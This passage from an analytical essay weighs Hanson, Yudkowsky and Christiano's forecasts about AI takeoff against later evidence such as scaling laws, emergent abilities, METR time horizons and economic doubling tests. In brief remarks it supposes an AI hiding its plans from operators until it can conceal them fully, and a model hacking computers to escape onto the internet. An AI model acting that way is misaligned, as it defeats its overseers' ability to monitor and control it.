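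Hanson and Yudkowsky could each claim a language model as a success by his own definitions. The model consists of a fairly short program and billions of learned weights. Hanson could call the weights content. Yudkowsky could reply that they include general skills, such as reasoning about causes, and that training has therefore discovered an architecture.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and the program surpassed them in about three days without using any of that knowledge.

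Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, in which a program can practice without learning anything about the outside world. But he thought Hanson would now have to add the assumption that the rest of the world contains vital facts that even a very fast AI would learn slowly and could not quickly absorb from humans. Yudkowsky suggested writing the assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

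*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was a very small piece of evidence. His view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content, and a Go program is a narrow tool. This is reasonable, but it means that success at any single game can be only weak evidence against his view.

1a3orn noted that DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated strategy game with hidden information, started by learning from human players. The review lists OpenAI's Dota 2 program as a similar case, but OpenAI trained it by having it play against itself.

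Language models are a better test of the assumption Yudkowsky wanted to write down. They need the human record, as Hanson would expect, but they absorb in months what people spent centuries writing, whereas Hanson expected machines to accumulate knowledge slowly. Needing knowledge slows an AI's takeoff only while that knowledge is hard to get. Much practical knowledge may still be hard to get, since people have never written down everything they know about calming a baby or running a research team.

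### Whether GPT-3 should have surprised Hanson

Yudkowsky told Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a single network that can do many different language tasks. As Yudkowsky remembered the debate, Hanson had expected developers to train AIs separately in many areas, with little carrying over from one to another. Yudkowsky recalled answering that humans design cars without a special part of the brain for it. For *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn searched the debate volume for words such as "car" and "cortex" and could not find this argument.

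Some passages in Hanson and Yudkowsky do fit Yudkowsky's memory. In 2008 Hanson doubted that a single measure of "smarts" could capture most of what different AIs can do. In 2011 he said that a human head contains millions of algorithms and that computers were slowly acquiring more of them. Someone who held that view would probably have been surprised that one network, trained to predict text, learned to translate, summarize and write code.

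But Hanson did not rule out general systems. He doubted that a machine could be generally smart without knowing many specific things, and GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of text. In 2011 he also cited Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, who argued that masses of data work better for language than elegant theories. Language models strongly support Norvig's view.

Yudkowsky came closer than Hanson to predicting general systems. He had argued that a machine with humanlike skill in one field would be able to learn others, and in 2011 he called learning a "core trick" that works across fields. But as 1a3orn points out, a system can have broad abilities without a simple design. Yudkowsky also said in 2011 that human intelligence looked like several major systems working together, each with a particular job. He later acknowledged that GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had argued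 for, and generalized more. The evidence on generality favors him over Hanson, but by less than he claimed.

### Cyc

Hanson was enthusiastic about Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, because he believed content would drive AI progress. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could modify its own methods of discovery. Eurisko improved itself for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until an AI had enough to read and learn on its own. Hanson found this plausible and in December 2008 praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration".

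Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol, then checking what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as ever, but Cyc would be left with a little simple mathematics. Hanson objected that people could not hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words with random symbols. This was a good objection, because a language model would fail in the same way if someone scrambled its vocabulary after training, yet it has clearly learned a lot about the world.

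Yudkowsky was still right about Cyc. Even in 2008, Hanson wrote that it contained too little common-sense knowledge to offer much hope of human-level AI soon. By 2011 he admitted that it did not learn fast and that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or stored it in the wrong format. Cyc's company still had customers in 2023 and claimed 25 million hand-entered statements, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, but machine learning had overtaken it at nearly everything.

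Lenat and Hanson correctly expected that an AI would need a great deal of knowledge, but they wrongly thought that people would have to supply most of it by hand before a machine could start to read.

### Brain emulations

In November 2008 Hanson guessed that emulations were somewhat more likely to arrive before directly programmed AI than after it. Trends suggested that emulation would take about two to six decades. He took the slow progress of AI at face value and noted that most older AI researchers thought success was many decades away.

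That range runs from 2028 to 2068, so it has not ended. But the forecast was about which technology would come first, and AI is far ahead. In 2023, 1a3orn judged emulations to be as far off as they had been in 2008. The miss is small, because Hanson only slightly favored emulations. If he gave them a 55% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave them 30% (both numbers are guesses), AI coming first would give Hanson a credit of 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or 0.64.

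Emulation would also have been a less gradual route. In the 2011 debate, Hanson admitted that an almost correct emulation is useless, while a correct one works as well as a person and its owners can copy it. If computing were already cheap when a team finished the first one, that team could quickly gain a large advantage. Hanson said this concrete scenario fit more of Yudkowsky's concerns, though he thought computing would probably still be expensive then. Language models became useful long before they reached human level, so AI has so far developed more gradually than it might have on the route Hanson favored.

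### How far away human-level AI was

Around 2012, Hanson asked in *AI Progress Estimate* how far AI research had come in the previous twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. For work on probability, the area he knew best, he guessed 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he saw a slowdown, because a 1988 book by Judea Pearl had been such a big advance.

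Hanson asked other experienced researchers the same questions about their own subfields. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers he collected between 2012 and 2017. Melanie Mitchell, for example, estimated 5% for analogical reasoning and also saw no acceleration.

At a constant pace, a field that covers 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years needs another 380 years to cover the rest, and one that covers 10% needs another 180. In his later book on emulations, Hanson wrote that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level at this rate, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take longer.

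*Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015) reports that AI researchers who simply gave a date for human-level AI put it thirty or forty years away, much sooner than Hanson's method implied. One explanation Grace offered was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or people who were hard to impress. AI Impacts later applied Hanson's method to a larger survey from 2016, in which 67% of respondents said progress was speeding up, and got a far shorter time than Hanson had.

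Hanson kept to his long estimates. He told Bergal (2019) that human-level AI was a century away, or perhaps several. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he answered that AGI would probably not arrive until 2150. He recalled that impressive demonstrations in 1983 had persuaded him that AI was close, so he left graduate school for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research. Similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and he had learned to distrust them.

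| Source | Basis | Time to human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, around 2012 | 5% to 10% of the distance in 20 years | 180 to 380 years |
| AI Impacts | Answers to Hanson's survey | 372 years from 2020 (median) |
| AI Impacts | The 2016 survey, by the same method | 36 years |
| Grace | Researchers' direct answers | 30 to 40 years |
| Bergal | Hanson's view in 2019 | A century or more |
| Hanson | His own judgment | Around 2150 |

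It is too early to judge a forecast of 2150, but we can already check the rate of progress behind it. Between 2012 and 2026, AI should have covered only another 3.5% to 7% of the distance to human-level ability at Hanson's rate. In those years, general-purpose models went from barely managing a conversation to writing working software and proving new theorems. Hanson's estimate looks badly wrong for language and reasoning, but better for physical skills, where progress has been slower.

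Faster growth in computing after 2012 explains part of the error. Suppose that the computing available to researchers doubled every two years from 1992 to 2012, and that every doubling brought the same amount of progress. Ten doublings then covered 5% to 10% of the distance, or 0.5% to 1% each, and the rest would take 90 to 190 more. Those would take 180 to 380 years at the old pace, but 45 to 95 years at one doubling every six months, the pace from 2012 to 2020. Even the corrected figure looks too long, so the researchers probably also overestimated how far they had to go.

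### Credit for the shape without the speed

Hanson's forecasts about the pace of AI progress and about emulations are largely the same mistake. He expected emulations to come first because AI progress seemed so slow, so counting the forecasts as independent failures would penalize him twice.

Hanson also used his forecast of small steps to support his mistaken forecast about pace. In AI Impacts' notes of their conversation with him, he argues that if progress is not lumpy and nobody knows how much research remains, people have little reason to think that human-level AI is five years away. He also saw no difference between the AI boom of the time and earlier ones.

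Hanson can be right that progress comes in small steps and still be wrong about how long it takes, because small steps can come quickly. His long timeline also assumed that the steps would keep coming at about the old rate, and his own views on hardware gave him a reason to doubt that. If progress depends on computing, it speeds up when people spend more on computing, so the average rate of progress over twenty years of modest budgets was a poor guide to the years after AlexNet.

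Whether Hanson comes out ahead of Yudkowsky overall depends on what a bystander wants to know. In a general test of judgment about AI, his miss on timing can easily cancel his success on computing, as an example with guessed percentages shows. Suppose Hanson's view implied a 70% chance that growing computing power would be a main driver of progress, and Yudkowsky's implied 25%. Dividing the first by the second gives Hanson a credit of 2.8. Suppose also that Hanson's view implied a 5% chance of AI as capable as today's by 2026, and Yudkowsky's implied 20%, though Yudkowsky refused to say even which decade human-level AI would arrive in. Hanson's credit for that outcome is 0.25. Multiplying the two credits gives 0.7, which slightly favors Yudkowsky because it is below 1.

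The result on computing is much more relevant than the date to the narrower question of how takeoff will go, because an AI that needs more hardware to improve will find it harder to pull ahead suddenly. But the date matters a great deal for deciding when to prepare. Bergal thought long timelines explained much of Hanson's disagreement with people working on AI risk about how much effort the subject deserved. Anyone who took Hanson's advice on timing in 2019 would have left much of that work for later generations.

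## Christiano's forecast that AI abilities would rise without large jumps

Hanson expected AI to improve in small steps because he thought a mind has a great many parts. Christiano disagreed with much of that view and thought it distracted from a simpler argument. His argument starts from the first premise of "Takeoff speeds", that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly worse one. Developers want useful systems, so they keep looking for improvements and adopt the easy ones early. That should leave few large improvements to find all at once.

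Christiano's economic forecast builds on the premise that AI abilities would rise without large jumps. Researchers can test this premise separately by checking whether measures of AI ability have climbed steadily or jumped.

### The argument from chimpanzees

The main objection is Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, which separated from humans only a few million years ago and have similar brains but far less effect on the world. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* explains that Yudkowsky and others infer from this that intelligence may have a "secret sauce", and that whoever finds it can advance very quickly. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar possibility, in which a single insight turns systems that only match patterns into truly intelligent ones.

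Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving offspring, not for doing science, and that traits can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for them. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so it should improve more steadily. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compared this to a physicist who learns abstract algebra to understand relativity. Years of physics make the algebra easy, so the physicist's skill at algebra jumps, but their skill at physics, which was the goal, does not.

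Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply in detail and remained unsure. He asked why other animals have so little culture, and gave 45% to the explanation most favorable to Christiano's view, that evolution is bad at selecting for skills like language, which need both a speaker and a listener. He gave 40% to an alternative, that culture suddenly becomes much more valuable once animals copy each other accurately enough. If each animal copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten animals before one gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. If this alternative is right, AI could improve abruptly even when its developers are aiming at the right thing. Ngo called his 45% and 40% estimates very rough.

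Yudkowsky thought Christiano had only given a reason why history might not repeat itself. Evolution turned an ape into a human by adding a fairly small number of genes, and a brain that evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes could also design a nuclear plant. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in design can sometimes greatly increase ability in many fields at once.

He also argued that a precursor with most of the technology may have little of the impact. The precursor to the first nuclear reactor, in a Chicago squash court, was the same reactor an hour earlier, when it could almost sustain a chain reaction. DeepMind's AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes well enough to start replacing other methods. An AI that can hide only 95% of its plans from its operators has good reason to do nothing until it can hide all of them.

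### What the forecast left open

The reactor satisfies Christiano's premise if the same reactor an hour earlier counts as "slightly worse". Christiano clearly meant more than that, but in his 2018 essay he didn't name a test of AI ability or a size of jump that would prove him wrong. The only measure he defined was growth in the world economy. One of his defenders wrote in 2021 that gradualists expect quite a few jumps, especially if someone goes looking for them, and claim only that extending past trends works better than the alternatives.

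Each side asked the other to be more specific. Yudkowsky challenged Christiano to predict the milestones and headlines of the next five years, though he admitted this seemed unfair. Christiano offered to forecast test scores, the money people pay for AI and the jobs it does, and asked Yudkowsky to suggest better measures if these were the wrong ones. They eventually agreed on a bet about a mathematics contest.

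Without an agreed measure, the fairest test is to check how far any single system exceeded the earlier trend on each of several measures.

### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Their *loss* measures how badly they do this. The lower the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher its loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models, more text and more computing. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used version of the curve in 2022:

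loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no model can predict language perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would require about 100 times as much computation and lower the loss to 1.81. The model's typical probability for the correct token would rise only from about 14% to 16%.

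This is about as smooth as anything in AI, but it describes how loss changes with computing, while Christiano forecast how ability would change over time. A company that suddenly spends 100 times as much can move far along a smooth curve in a single release. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, announced the year before.

### Whether GPT-3 broke the trend

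Readers of the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether GPT-3 was a trend break. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who sided with Christiano, posted a graph of the best results on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers had long used to test language models. The test measures *perplexity*, another way to express loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. OpenAI reported a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, against 35.8 for the best earlier model tested in the same way. Barnett estimated that ordinary progress would have taken another year or two to reach GPT-3's score, and he did not find that lead very impressive. He suggested that GPT-3 had attracted so much attention partly because OpenAI was good at marketing.

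The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that OpenAI's marketing had consisted of posting a paper that many readers at first found disappointing. Gwern thought perplexity was the wrong measure because it did not predict which skills a model would have. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and nobody had predicted the perplexity at which this would happen. Gwern asked what perplexity a model would need to hack computers and escape onto the internet, and imagined a gradualist who could answer only by extrapolating the perplexity trend.

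Barnett withdrew the word "marketing" but defended the rest. He had claimed only that GPT-3's measured performance was predictable, and he knew of no one on Christiano's side who had said its skills were impossible. Another reader pointed out that perplexity is sometimes more informative. When Google tested a chatbot, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell.

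Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and said he cared little whether perplexity kept falling smoothly, because what mattered was when particular abilities would appear. He compared the gradualist argument to a shell game in which people point to smooth underlying trends while the visible abilities make odd jumps.

By Barnett's estimate, GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend on Penn Treebank, which is a noticeable jump but smaller than one of several years. There was no earlier trend for the skills Gwern cared about. Neither side had predicted in 2018 what a model of GPT-3's size could do, so neither gets credit for predicting its skills.

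### Emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues studied skills of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit additions right until they reached about 13 billion weights, after which their scores rose sharply.

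Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Exact-match* scoring gives a model credit only when its whole answer is correct. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. In this invented example, the error rate per token halves whenever computing grows tenfold:

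| Computing | Tokens wrong | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 95% | 60% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think that the first two models could not do the task at all and that the ability appeared suddenly in the third.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests showed up under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives no partial credit. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the jump became a smooth improvement. They could also make image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

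But harsh scoring is sometimes appropriate. A hacker who has to get ten steps right gains little from getting nine right. In such a case, the sudden change in what a system can accomplish is real, even though its performance on each step improves smoothly. Anyone who measured that performance and knew how many steps there were could have predicted the change.

Later work found some jumps that scoring does not explain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on several tests of knowledge and mathematics, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on a task, which makes an emergent ability appear earlier. From the results, they could sometimes predict where the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as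 much computing.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small models in 2025, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the training data. On some tasks, a few copies learned the skill and the rest failed, with little in between. The chance of learning it rose smoothly with model size. A developer can usually afford to train only one copy of its largest model, so it would see only whether that copy learned the skill.

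This research supports Christiano's view that a continuous change usually underlies an apparent jump, but it gives less support to the idea that people will see a dangerous ability coming. A fourfold increase in computing is little warning when companies increase computing by more than that between generations of models.

### Time horizons

The *time horizon* is easier to interpret than perplexity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI is predicted to complete at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, then runs each AI model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% horizon is the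 human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The size of a model's measured advance depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a large advance, but that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. On METR's kind of curve, those two figures imply that the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length.

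METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of five leading models. The last two columns below compare the time between releases with the time the same improvement would have taken on the seven-month trend.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Months since previous model | Months needed on the old trend |
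|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 | 21 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 21 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 8 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 6 | 14 |

GPT-4 was the furthest ahead of the trend, by 17 months. That figure overstates its lead, because the table dates GPT-3.5 from the launch of ChatGPT, and OpenAI had offered earlier versions that year. None of these models was several years ahead of the trend. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were both well ahead of it, so the trend itself seems to have become steeper.

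These two models are a better test because METR had named its measure before they came out. The best model it had measured in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have brought this to 2 hours 44 minutes a year later. METR had also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, which would have given between 4 and 13 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 fits the faster range. A 2026 blog post also titled *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at ten times a year after METR updated its tasks that January, which is a doubling about every 3.6 months.

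The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. As Lee notes, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its limits. That range covers almost four doublings, or about two years of progress at the old rate, so a jump of that size could have happened without METR being able to confirm it.

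The trend has survived several checks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most results stayed within the old confidence intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times, including tasks that some people had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's most skilled people did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

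Another objection is that the tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. The length of real research task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam's figures show no jump either, so this dispute is about speed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also wrote in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI's abilities were getting harder to measure.

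### The capabilities index

To calculate the capabilities index that researchers also use to compare open and closed models, Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of ability, and that each test has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Under this formula, scores on a test rise slowly while it is far too hard for models, quickly when they can do about half of it, and slowly again once they have nearly solved it. The index removes this S-shape to give the underlying ability, so it can keep rising after the older tests have become too easy.

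In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year since then. A gradualist can accept this acceleration more easily than a jump, since each new best model was still only a little better than the one before. But the index may hide jumps, because it combines dozens of tests and a sudden leap on one barely moves the total.

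Anthropic's progress has sped up again since then. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the results of METR's review of the company's internal data in autumn 2026. On the index Anthropic uses, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought most of the increase came from AI's help with the research. It warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

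The shape of this curve depends on which models it includes. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can support a case for a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate. When unreleased models are included, the step disappears and the curve gets steadily steeper. Outsiders may therefore see a jump where the developer sees continuous progress, which matters if outsiders are the ones who need the warning.

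### How often technologies jump

Steady progress in AI would be stronger evidence for Christiano's forecast if large jumps were common in technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. Twenty had at least one jump worth ten years of earlier progress. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump worth at least a century that also stood out clearly from a well-established trend. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats 32% as a loose upper limit. Neither of its AI cases, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate of the image-recognition network AlexNet, had a jump of even ten years.

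*A prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them (24%) had probably involved a big jump. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies judged likely to have jumped, and confirmed jumps in three. A comment on the post points out that the 32% figure leaves out every technology that AI Impacts considered but did not pursue, so it cannot show how common jumps are in general.

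These percentages cover very long periods. In the AI Impacts data, the average trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one on a given measure between 2018 and 2026 would be under 1%. This estimate is crude because much of the data comes from centuries when technology hardly changed, but it suggests that eight years without such a jump would be unsurprising.

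The jumps that did happen often involved a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes how airplanes got faster and flew further every year after 1903 but could not yet cross the Atlantic nonstop. Ships held the record for the fastest crossing until 1919, when a plane with enough range crossed about four times as fast. Nuclear weapons also depend on a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. They were thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as earlier explosives, which had improved only about fourfold in a thousand years.

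The Atlantic flight fits both sides' arguments. There were many slightly worse planes beforehand, as Christiano would expect, but they contributed nothing to the record for crossing the ocean, as Yudkowsky would expect. Grace thinks people could sometimes have predicted such a jump by watching the right trends, as with the first intercontinental missiles, which had to travel very fast to go that far.

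A threshold of ten years is also too high for a field as fast as AI. At one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by more than 140,000, taking models from one-hour tasks to tasks lasting about 70 working years. Even a two-year jump would multiply it by eleven, which could be enough to catch a safety team unprepared.

### Smooth progress that was faster than expected

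Progress without large jumps can still surprise nearly everyone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

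Todd's own forecasts were more ambitious than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year before that. He did well on METR's 80% time horizon, for which he predicted 6 hours by the end of 2026. Most forecasters had predicted 3 hours, which AI reached in April.

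Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread what steady progress looks like on a test. Going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has barely moved for a year may be about to rise very quickly.

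One group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks. The following year was harder to forecast. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of the 50% time horizon for the whole of 2026 looked clearly too low by early March.

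The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. The 28-year error doesn't show a break in trend, because the 2054 date was an opinion rather than an extension of a measured trend. Test scores in mathematics had been rising quickly the whole time.

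Christiano's premise does not imply any of these dates, so the errors do not count against it. But they weaken one reason for wanting it to be true, which is the hope that gradual progress would give people time to see powerful AI coming. Most people who tried to forecast AI progress looked at fairly smooth curves and still underestimated it.

### Curves found afterwards

FrontierMath scores show how easy it is to find a smooth curve after the fact. The best score was 2% in late 2024, 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. This rise is very steep in percentage terms but looks much steadier when converted to the odds of solving a problem. Those odds grew about 34-fold in the first year or so and 23-fold in the next nine months, which is close to exponential growth with a slight acceleration.

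But this leaves out OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the score from 2% to 24% in December 2024. With o3 included, the odds grew about 15-fold almost at once, only doubled over the next year, and then grew 23-fold in nine months. An analyst could honestly present FrontierMath as evidence of either smooth progress or jumps, depending on which scores they include.

A smooth trend is much weaker evidence for gradualism if someone picks the measure afterwards, as an invented example shows. Suppose a gradualist names one measure in advance and gives it a 90% chance of rising smoothly, while the pessimist's view implies 30%. If it does rise smoothly, the result favors the gradualist by a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.30, or 3. Now suppose nobody names a measure in advance, and ten independent ones are available afterwards. Even on the pessimist's view, the chance that at least one rises smoothly is 1 − 0.7^10,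 or about 97%. Finding a smooth one is almost certain on either view, so the ratio is barely above 1.

For the same reason, jumps that critics find by searching for them do not refute Christiano's forecast. A sudden improvement in three-digit addition, for example, does not count against it, because he never mentioned addition in his forecast.

So Christiano deserves little credit for the smooth curves of 2018 to 2024, since he had not said which ones to watch. The record since METR published its trend in March 2025 is better evidence, because anyone could have bet on the time horizon from then on. The time horizon rose faster than the main estimate, but without a clear jump of several years' progress. Still, Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that there might be plenty of smooth trend lines underneath even as the world ended. A bystander who accepts that this was his view can give Christiano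 only slightly more credit for this result than for the earlier ones.

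## Christiano's forecast that weaker AI would transform the economy first

Christiano was more specific about the economy than about test scores. He used world output to measure how much weaker AI would transform the world before takeoff.

World output has not changed much yet, so this forecast is still open. But in their 2021 exchange Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed how much AI would earn in the meantime, how much people would invest in it, and whether the chipmaker Nvidia could keep charging so much. There is now evidence on all three questions.

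### The four-year doubling test

By Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. At a steady growth rate r, output doubles in n years when (1 + r)^n = 2, which gives these rates:

| Time to double | Growth per year |
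|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 23 years | 3.1%, the forecast for 2026 |

Output can double in four years without steady growth, for example if it grows by 8%, 13%, 22% and then 35%. Christiano expected AI that could raise growth to something like 50% a year to arrive years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that takeoff would be fast by this definition. He later raised this to between 40% and 50%, but said that almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary.

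A simple model he used shows where that boundary is. Suppose AI can replace people at any work, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was only 1/81, so the total rose from about 1 to 2 over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, and takeoff would be slow.

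If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output rises from 0.5 to 2, taking the total from 1.5 to 3. The total had grown by only half over the previous four years, so this takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew smoothly. Christiano's test therefore depends on how quickly AI's contribution grows as well as how smoothly. He thought real takeoffs would be slower than the model suggests because people and AIs produce more together than separately.

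### Historical precedents

For AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched historical estimates of world output for precedents. He checked whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long.

He found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled in the 6,000 years before that, when farming began, with no earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years, though the records for this period are sparse. Output doubled again in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but this case does not count because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200.

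Growth since the industrial revolution has therefore always passed Christiano's test, which partly supports his view that slow takeoff is normal. But the apparent exceptions came with farming or soon after it, and farming is one of the few past changes big enough to compare with advanced AI. There have been too few changes of that size to estimate how often they fail the test.

### Why Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth

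Yudkowsky told Christiano that he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, as long as an AI then consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling.

He thought that regulation and bureaucracy hold back growth more than a shortage of intelligence does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. Perfect machine translation would not open borders to foreign workers, and an AI that could build houses would still need planning permission. He thought the economy rewarded only inventions clever enough to get around such obstacles. His example was Bitcoin, which escaped the regulators, whereas a slightly better version of e-gold, an early private digital currency, would have been illegal.

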